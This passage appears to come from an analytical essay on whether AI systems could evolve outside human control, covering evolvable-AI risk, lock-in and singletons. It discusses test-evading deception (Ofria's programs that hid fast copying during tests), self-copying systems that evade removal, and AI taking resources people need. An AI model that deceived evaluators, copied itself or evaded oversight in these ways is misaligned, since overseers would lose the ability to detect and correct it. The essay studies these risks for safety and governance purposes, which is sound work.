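Thousands of people copy and modify open-weight models, and nobody coordinates them. Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues, who argue that this looks more like a wild ecosystem than a breeding program. A company may select for docility, but the platforms and users who adapt its model may prefer systems that hold people's attention or get past filters.

Boudry replies that breeding was rarely centralised. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties through many separate decisions, often unconscious ones. He adds that breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce a single type, as the variety of dogs suggests. Some breeders will want harmful traits, but he blames the resulting harm on human intentions, as with tobacco companies that design addictive cigarettes.

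His point about variety holds for traits on which users disagree. But if nearly all users slightly prefer a system that interrupts them less often for approval, that preference will add up across the population. Later selectors can also reverse the choices of earlier ones. Suppose a developer is 20% less likely to release a model with some trait, but users make 50% more derivatives of models that have it. Models with the trait then have 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, times the fitness of models without it, so the trait spreads despite the developer's efforts.

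Whether these people count as breeders depends partly on how the word is defined. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for farmers who kept their best animals without intending to change the breed. Each farmer controlled which of their animals reproduced, but nobody controlled how the breed changed as a result. Open-weight models are similar. A regulator could still influence how they evolve by changing what users want or are allowed to do, but this would not work on systems that copied themselves.

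*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* claims that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without any human intervention. bturtel objects in *Darwin's LLMs* that parasites evolve even though they depend on their hosts' bodies. Traits of AI models can likewise spread through developers' decisions. This objection is correct, but it shows only that selection occurs. Boudry and Friederich deny that selection favours traits against the developers' wishes, and the objection doesn't show that it does.

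### Rare failures and deception

In a letter published in PNAS in July 2026, Boudry said that the closeness of the danger had been overstated. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding under human control can go wrong. Evaluators of complex AI systems will have to rely on what Müller and colleagues call "phenotypic" testing, observing how a system behaves without fully understanding why. Such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

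They give no data, but a hypothetical example shows how tests can miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of revealing it. A system that passes all 10,000 could still fail as often as three times in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean 30,000 failures over 100 million tasks.

Boudry and Friederich considered a similar worry. They replied that breeders before modern genetics knew nothing of the molecular basis of inheritance and worked largely by trial and error, but their selection was not blind in the way that favours selfishness. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks but is less helpful against Müller and colleagues, because a rare failure can be catastrophic without being selfish or favoured by selection. The Lenape potato passed the tests its breeders thought to run. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge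 progress in understanding models' internal mechanisms, which would make evaluators less dependent on observing behaviour.

A system that behaves well only during tests is harder for developers to select against. Boudry and Friederich argue that a system would need to be selfish already to hide its motives, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. They add that deception would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry also attributes much of the apparent deception in current models to their skill at continuing a story, such as writing what a rogue AI might say when placed in a story about one.

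Deception could still evolve without any motive, as Boudry accepts. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes compiled by Joel Lehman and colleagues, includes an example. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The population sped up anyway, because programs evolved that recognised the test environment and did not copy themselves there.

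Ofria's programs copied themselves, so the case resembles an imperfectly policed ecosystem more than ordinary AI development. But it shows that a filter can favour programs that behave differently during a test, even programs far too simple to have intentions. Similarly, in Harris's model, a small reward for misleading evaluators can eventually maximise deception.

Boudry replies that deception currently lowers a model's fitness because developers retrain models that deceive. This is true only of deception that developers detect. Müller and colleagues think the effect of deception matters more than its origin. Whether it evolved or came from training, deception could help a system influence people and eventually reproduce with heritable variation.

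### Incomplete control

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, any imperfect control of reproduction will select most strongly for ways to escape that control. It compares this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts that this applies to feral AI systems and expects that people could not eradicate them completely.

The strength of this effect depends on how many systems defenders remove and whether any evasive variants exist when removal begins. Suppose 1,000 self-copying systems are running, and each makes three copies before it stops. Defenders remove some fraction of the new copies before these can copy themselves. One copy in 100,000 is a new evasive variant, which defenders catch half as often as the others.

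| Share of ordinary copies removed | Surviving copies per ordinary system | Advantage of evasive variants | Chance that any evasive variant arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.75 times | Almost certain eventually |
| 70% | 0.9 | 2.2 times | 26% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 5.5 times | 4% |
| 99% | 0.03 | 50 times | 3% |

Stricter control gives evasive variants a larger advantage, as the biologists claim, but it also shrinks the population that could produce them. When defenders remove 90% of copies, the ordinary systems usually die out before an evasive one appears. Acting early helps more than raising the removal rate from 90% to 99%. If only ten systems were running at the start, the chance of an evasive variant appearing at a 90% removal rate would be about one in 2,000.

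The result is very different if evasive variants already exist. At a removal rate of 90%, each evasive variant leaves 1.65 surviving copies, so its lineage grows while the non-evasive ones disappear. Both situations occur in medicine. *Asynchrony between virus diversity and antibody selection limits influenza virus evolution* notes that HIV does not readily evolve resistance to preventive drugs, but can do so when someone already infected takes them, because a large and varied population of viruses is then present.

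Heavy treatment can even backfire when resistant variants are present. In the mouse experiments in *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, higher drug doses led to larger populations of resistant malaria parasites. One likely reason is that the drug removed the susceptible parasites that had been competing with the resistant ones. Beyond a certain point, the extra treatment did not improve the animals' health.

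Farmers have responded to such problems by containing pests instead of trying to eradicate them. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* finds that containment might benefit some patients but would fail sooner than standard treatment in other situations. It would be an odd policy for self-copying AI systems, because it would mean leaving some of them running to compete with the evasive ones.

Control can select for traits other than evasion. *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of periodicity in treatment coverage* cites evidence that imperfect treatments can change how easily a pathogen spreads and how much harm it does. AI systems that people try to control might similarly evolve to copy themselves faster or hide on more computers.

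The calculation probably makes control look too easy, because it assumes that evasive variants arise by accident. A capable system might design one, which would raise the rate far above one in 100,000. Müller and colleagues therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Such control is hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which people can copy without permission.

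### How near the danger is

Both sides agree that it would be dangerous for AI systems to reproduce without supervision, and that governments should try to prevent it. Boudry thinks such systems should probably be illegal. He expects that some will eventually escape by accident or be released on purpose.

Boudry and Müller and colleagues disagree about how soon AI systems could start to evolve outside human control. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry had already argued that the outcome depends entirely on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He considers all AI development so far to be domestication. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without human help. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it could lead to uncontrolled evolution.

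A feral population would require more than a single act of copying. It would also have to obtain computing power repeatedly, survive attempts to remove it and pass changes on to its copies. Neither side gives a date or a probability for a population doing all of this.

Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding about the April paper's warning of a "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, unlike any AI system. Müller and colleagues agree, and say they meant that people already knew before the pandemic how such viruses reach humans and could have restricted those routes.

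They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This supports cheap restrictions on self-copying systems even if Boudry is right about the timing. They further claim that the only acceptable policy is to prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. That goes well beyond the principle because it disregards what a measure costs.

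The two sides also disagree about how much damage feral systems would do. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently and obedient AI systems help the defenders. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Szathmáry's institute replies, in effect, that AI systems and people need some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would eventually take what people need to survive. The parasite comparison fits AI systems that depend on people for electricity and hardware, but is weaker for systems that don't.

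Serious harm may not require high intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence. *Robot Evolution* argues that physical robots that evolved could be dangerous with only animal-level intelligence, especially if they cooperated in large numbers, as ants do.

### Measurable thresholds

A regulator who accepts the distinction between breeders and ecosystems still needs to know when a system is moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published in July, propose an "evolvability risk assessment". It would examine a whole agent, including its memory and tools as well as its language model, for five properties:

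- It can create new copies or instances by itself.
- Prompts, memories, code or other changes persist and pass to later copies.
- Something produces variation, such as rewriting, further training or merging.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, user engagement or success at avoiding removal.
- It has access to an outside environment through a web browser, cloud computing, robots or similar means.

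They cite Continual Harness as an example of why this is urgent. In it, an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. A test of the underlying model before release would not cover those revisions.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, which show where each prompt, memory, tool and merged model came from. They would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Every variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests under conditions unlike its training.

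These rules are clearer than a general call for human control, but most are closer to prohibitions than to measurements. Rana and Singh do not specify how much of each property is too much. The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least three of the five properties, since its agents inherit code, modify it and compete on test scores. Yet people wrote its selection rule and can stop it at any time. Counting properties would therefore not distinguish a productive breeding program from a system about to escape human control.

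One possible measure of human control over copying is the average number of working copies that each system makes without anyone's approval, not counting copies that are removed. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. A lineage dies out if the number stays below 1 and can grow if it rises above 1. Developers could estimate it in a sealed test environment, although a system that recognised the test might copy itself less there than it would outside.

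## Exact copying and coordination over the long term

Human control over AI copying has to succeed every year, because it fails if a lineage escapes even once. Several philosophers and AI researchers have therefore asked whether anything could end selection permanently. Some would put a single authority in charge of everyone, and others would copy values so exactly that they never change. A third group thinks selection among values may end without either, because agents with very different values could compete equally well.

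### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways competition could eliminate what people value. Both begin with uploads, human minds running as software. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers would grow until most earned barely enough to keep running.

In the first scenario, uploads that outsource arithmetic, language and even personal decisions to specialised modules work more efficiently than those that do everything themselves, and gradually displace them. The eventual result might be a rich, technologically advanced economy in which nothing is conscious. In the second scenario, minds stay conscious, but those that spend time on friendship, art or games lose out to those that never stop working.

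Bostrom argues that past progress gives little reason to rule out either outcome, but he does not predict either one. He doubts that art and humour would survive as costly signals of ability, like a peacock's tail, because uploads would not need to attract mates and an auditor could inspect a mind's abilities directly. Many costly signals also have no value in themselves. Chiefs on the north-west coast of America, for example, once competed for status by destroying their own wealth.

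Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep their consciousness and their interests. People could try to protect these agents by preventing more ruthless competitors from arising. Error-correcting codes could eliminate random mutation, but minds also change as they learn, grow and combine modules. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to have more copies of themselves, so the ruthless variants already exist. Bostrom therefore prefers to change which traits increase fitness, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds.

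A country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, so selection among countries would replace selection within it. It might even drop the policy before any rival overtook it, because it expected to lose. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution, meaning a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a stable alliance. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) adds that one could also form if all advanced cultures came to share values, or if a moral code spread whose followers favoured each other.

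Whether the word "only" is justified depends on how easily the strong can take things from the weak. If territory is easy to defend, a slow-growing eudaemonic country could keep its own forever. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because its competitors would take nearly all the unclaimed resources. He also admits that some eudaemonic agents might survive an open war. Advanced minds may be able to make permanent, verifiable commitments to an alliance, and some eudaemonic agents would happen to join the winning side. The winners would then form a singleton anyway, after much destruction.

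### How an institution could keep its goals

A singleton would have to keep its own goals from changing. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that this will be possible once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They think AGI-based institutions could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say much less about whether anyone will do this.

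The institution first has to store its goals. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its writers would have thought about new problems, but an institution could store an entire AI mind that had discussed many such cases with its founders. Digital error correction can keep the file intact. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of having a particular bit wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is about three in a trillion. With five copies, it falls to about one in 10^17. A fire or meteor can damage many bits at once, so the institution would also keep copies in distant places.

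The institution then needs AI systems that faithfully pursue those goals. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution in control of the world would face an easier problem than today's developers do. It would need only human-level systems, and because it could ban rival systems, the ones it used could be slow and expensive.

Even a faithful system might change as it learned about the world. Error correction does not prevent this, because the computer would be processing the new information correctly. The institution could reset most systems often and have less experienced copies supervise the rest. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each a different summary of the facts and compare their answers. This would remove random changes, but not changes that all the copies shared. If an argument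 persuaded every copy to abandon the original goal, a vote among them would not reveal a problem. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could avoid such arguments altogether, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy.

Finally, the institution must prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic power and can build as many loyal AI systems as it needs. It would have to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. At the extreme, it could assign an AI system to watch each person, though they doubt that this would be necessary. They estimate that enough computing power for one such system cost about $10 an hour in 2022. For eight billion people, that is about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's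 annual output. If computing became six times cheaper each decade, the slowest past rate they cite, the annual cost would fall below $20 trillion in 20 years.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that AI systems can be made loyal and stay loyal. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. Karnofsky (2021) was more cautious in *Weak point in "most important century"*, where he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape the distant future and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

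### What exact copying leaves to selection

Exact copying prevents new variation within a lineage, but lineages still differ from each other, and selection acts on those differences more effectively. In the earlier population of 1,000, copying errors made a trait rarer even though it raised fitness by 20%. With perfect copying, the same trait would spread from 50% to 99% of the population in about 25 generations.

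Exact copying benefits a ruthless lineage as much as a kind one. If both can preserve their values perfectly and the ruthless one grows faster, it takes over and then stays the same, much as locked copies do under η-locking in Harris's model. Selection then stops, but only because it has already eliminated the alternatives. Whether error correction protects good values therefore depends on who has power when it comes into use. This is why Finnveden and colleagues assume a dominant institution.

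### Persistent path dependence

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks such dominance could come soon. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he looks for events that could easily have gone differently, and whose effects would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably make the future better or worse. He prefers "path dependence" to "lock-in" because a society may stay the same even though its rulers could change it, if they never want to.

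Many past sources of change might disappear. A digital ruler need not die and leave power to successors with different views, as past rulers have. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his own mind into every member of the Politburo, the police and the army. The designers of AI systems might be able to choose their systems' values exactly, which parents have never been able to do with their children. New inventions have upset social orders in the past, but eventually there may be little left to invent.

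It is unclear how much each of these changes would matter by itself. Finnveden and colleagues mention an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Rivals and rebels evidently remove dictators too, so a ruler who did not age would still need protection from them.

A government does not need all of this protection at the start. It could secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in an essay for Forethought. It works only if the risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10%, the chance of survival is 35% after ten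 periods, or about 10,000 years, and keeps falling towards zero.

MacAskill also describes a way for competition to end without a singleton. Star systems may be so far apart that attacking one would never be worthwhile. Whoever first settled a system could keep it indefinitely, and a group that grew slowly would lose nothing it already had. Selection would still act during the race to claim the systems, and the winners' values would last. The race could begin soon after AI greatly speeds up technological progress, because sending small probes to every star in the galaxy might take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

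He expects uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be, measured as variance, to fall by about a third by 2100, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement that relies on AGI arriving this century and probably causing very rapid technological growth.

### Competing first and spending later

Values might also survive competition without any authority to protect them. Carl Shulman made this argument in 2012, and *AGI and Lock-in* later cited it. He imagined two civilisations that start settling the universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. The first can copy the second's strategy, expanding as fast as possible until it reaches the most distant galaxies available, and only then spend its resources on happy lives.

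The happier civilisation's probes would have to carry instructions about what to do later. These would add little to a large probe, and Shulman suggested they might slow it by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, the civilisation would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and random delays would matter far more than that.

The argument depends on the race between probes ending. The universe is expanding, and the most distant galaxies, billions of light-years away, are already out of reach, so selection has only a limited time to act. If probes could keep spreading forever, the slightly faster ones would eventually surround the slower ones and claim almost everything beyond them.

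In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar argument about AI. He imagines that AI systems with values hostile to people control 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, he divides the people into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the hostile AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people together should keep 99%. People can copy any strategy the AI finds, as long as the strategy gains resources that serve many purposes.

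Values would then be neutral traits, with no effect on fitness. Finnveden and colleagues note that this could help values stabilise without any institution designed for the purpose.

The symmetry requires people to copy the strategy completely. Suppose the AI spends all its resources on gaining influence, while people spend one-tenth of theirs on influence and the rest on living well. People then spend 9.9 units on influence for every unit the AI spends, and the AI's eventual share rises from 1% to about 9%. People also have to trust the AI systems that carry out the strategy for them. A system that keeps asking what its users want may be slower than one that pursues a fixed goal of its own.

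### The cost of keeping one's values

Critics of this separation between values and competition point out that preserving values takes effort. An agent that wants its successors to share its aims has to test them, and may reject a more capable design because it cannot predict what aims that design would have. An agent that is content for any successor to prosper can skip the tests, copy itself freely, and send the copies far away without worrying that they will change. Countries often lost control of their colonies, but founding them still spread much of the parent country's culture.

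Recklessness also has to be inherited to persist, and a lineage that accepts any successor may soon produce careful ones. Selection might therefore favour a moderate degree of stability, which could vary with circumstances. Haste should be most advantageous where unclaimed resources are plentiful and new designs are hard to test. Both conditions may hold during a rapid transition to advanced AI.

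Even a small disadvantage matters if it recurs. Suppose two groups are identical except that one checks its successors' values, which makes its resources multiply each period by a factor 1% lower than the other group's. The table shows the careful group's share of all resources.

| Periods elapsed | Careful group starts with 50% | Careful group starts with 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 97% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 39% |
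| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.4% |

A careful group that starts with a 99% share and falls behind its rivals by 1% each period loses its majority after about 457 periods. If it started with 50% and fell behind by 1% only once, its share would drop to 49.7% and stay there. Shulman's probes are closer to this second case, since their instructions put them at very little disadvantage and the race ends before that disadvantage can build up.

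A group can grow even as its share falls. If the reckless group grows by 5% per period, the careful one grows by almost 4% and is 48 times its original size after 100 periods. But resources are limited. The Sun produces roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as people use today. If energy use grew by 5% per period, it would reach that limit after about 630 periods, and a careful group that began with half of everything would have about 0.2%. If energy use doubled each period, it would reach the limit after only 44 periods, and the careful group would still have 39%. For a fixed proportional disadvantage per period, faster growth gives selection less time to act before resources run out.

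The net effect could also be an advantage, because testing successors catches defects as well as changes in values, and groups of copies that share the same goals may cooperate better than strangers do. Nobody has measured any of this for AI systems, so the 1% is only an illustration. A disadvantage of one in a million per period would reduce a 50% share by only about a hundredth of a percentage point in 400 periods.

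Robin Hanson's 1998 model of space settlement led him to a less hopeful conclusion than Shulman's. In the model, settlers who burn more of their resources to travel faster reach new systems first, so those at the frontier descend mainly from the ones who burned the most. Hanson has accepted that patient settlers could compete equally hard and use what is left later, provided they control enough of the frontier at the start, but he thinks this would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming a probe to wait is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience. Shulman is right if designers can specify what the probe should eventually do and trust it to remain loyal, but this is also the least certain step in the argument for stable institutions.

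### Outsiders and internal rivals

A central authority could stop caution from being a competitive disadvantage by requiring it of everyone, but this fails if some competitors stay outside. Suppose an agreement covers 99.9% of the world's AI computing power and limits its growth to 2% a month, while the few outsiders grow by 10% a month. The outsiders would overtake the members in less than eight years. To prevent this, the members would have to act early, when they have up to 999 times as much computing power, and be willing to use that advantage.

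Members also need a way to check that the others comply. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build their military and police AI systems to obey the same treaty, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to confirm it. That would require much better tools for understanding AI systems than exist now. Enforcement is harder across space because orders to a distant colony could take thousands of years to arrive. Bostrom proposes giving every colonising system a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on, and delaying settlement until this can be done reliably.

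A singleton without outside rivals would still contain agencies, firms and AI systems competing for budgets and influence. Like an animal's body, it would need to suppress harmful competition among its parts. For example, if an agency's budget grew with the number of threats it reported, agencies that exaggerated threats would expand. The taxes and bans Bostrom proposes could counter such selection only if the officials and systems enforcing them did not gain from weakening them.

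### Preserving bad values

Stopping selection could also protect a harmful regime from the rivals that would otherwise replace it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. A global regime with loyal AI systems would have no foreign enemies and no soldiers who might change sides. The harmful norms that worry Hanson could persist for the same reason.

Bostrom accepts that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that trying to create one might produce permanent oppression. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to seize global power are more likely than average to be sadistic or narcissistic. A ruler with global power would never have to listen to an opposing argument. If the ruler could also design the population, its members might sincerely approve of the regime, so their support would not be evidence that it was good.

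Refusing all stability is also risky, because someone else could lock in bad values later. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. This seems better than fixing a detailed set of values now, but the institution would also have to control copying. If every upload or AI system had a vote, the faction that copied itself fastest could win elections without persuading anyone.
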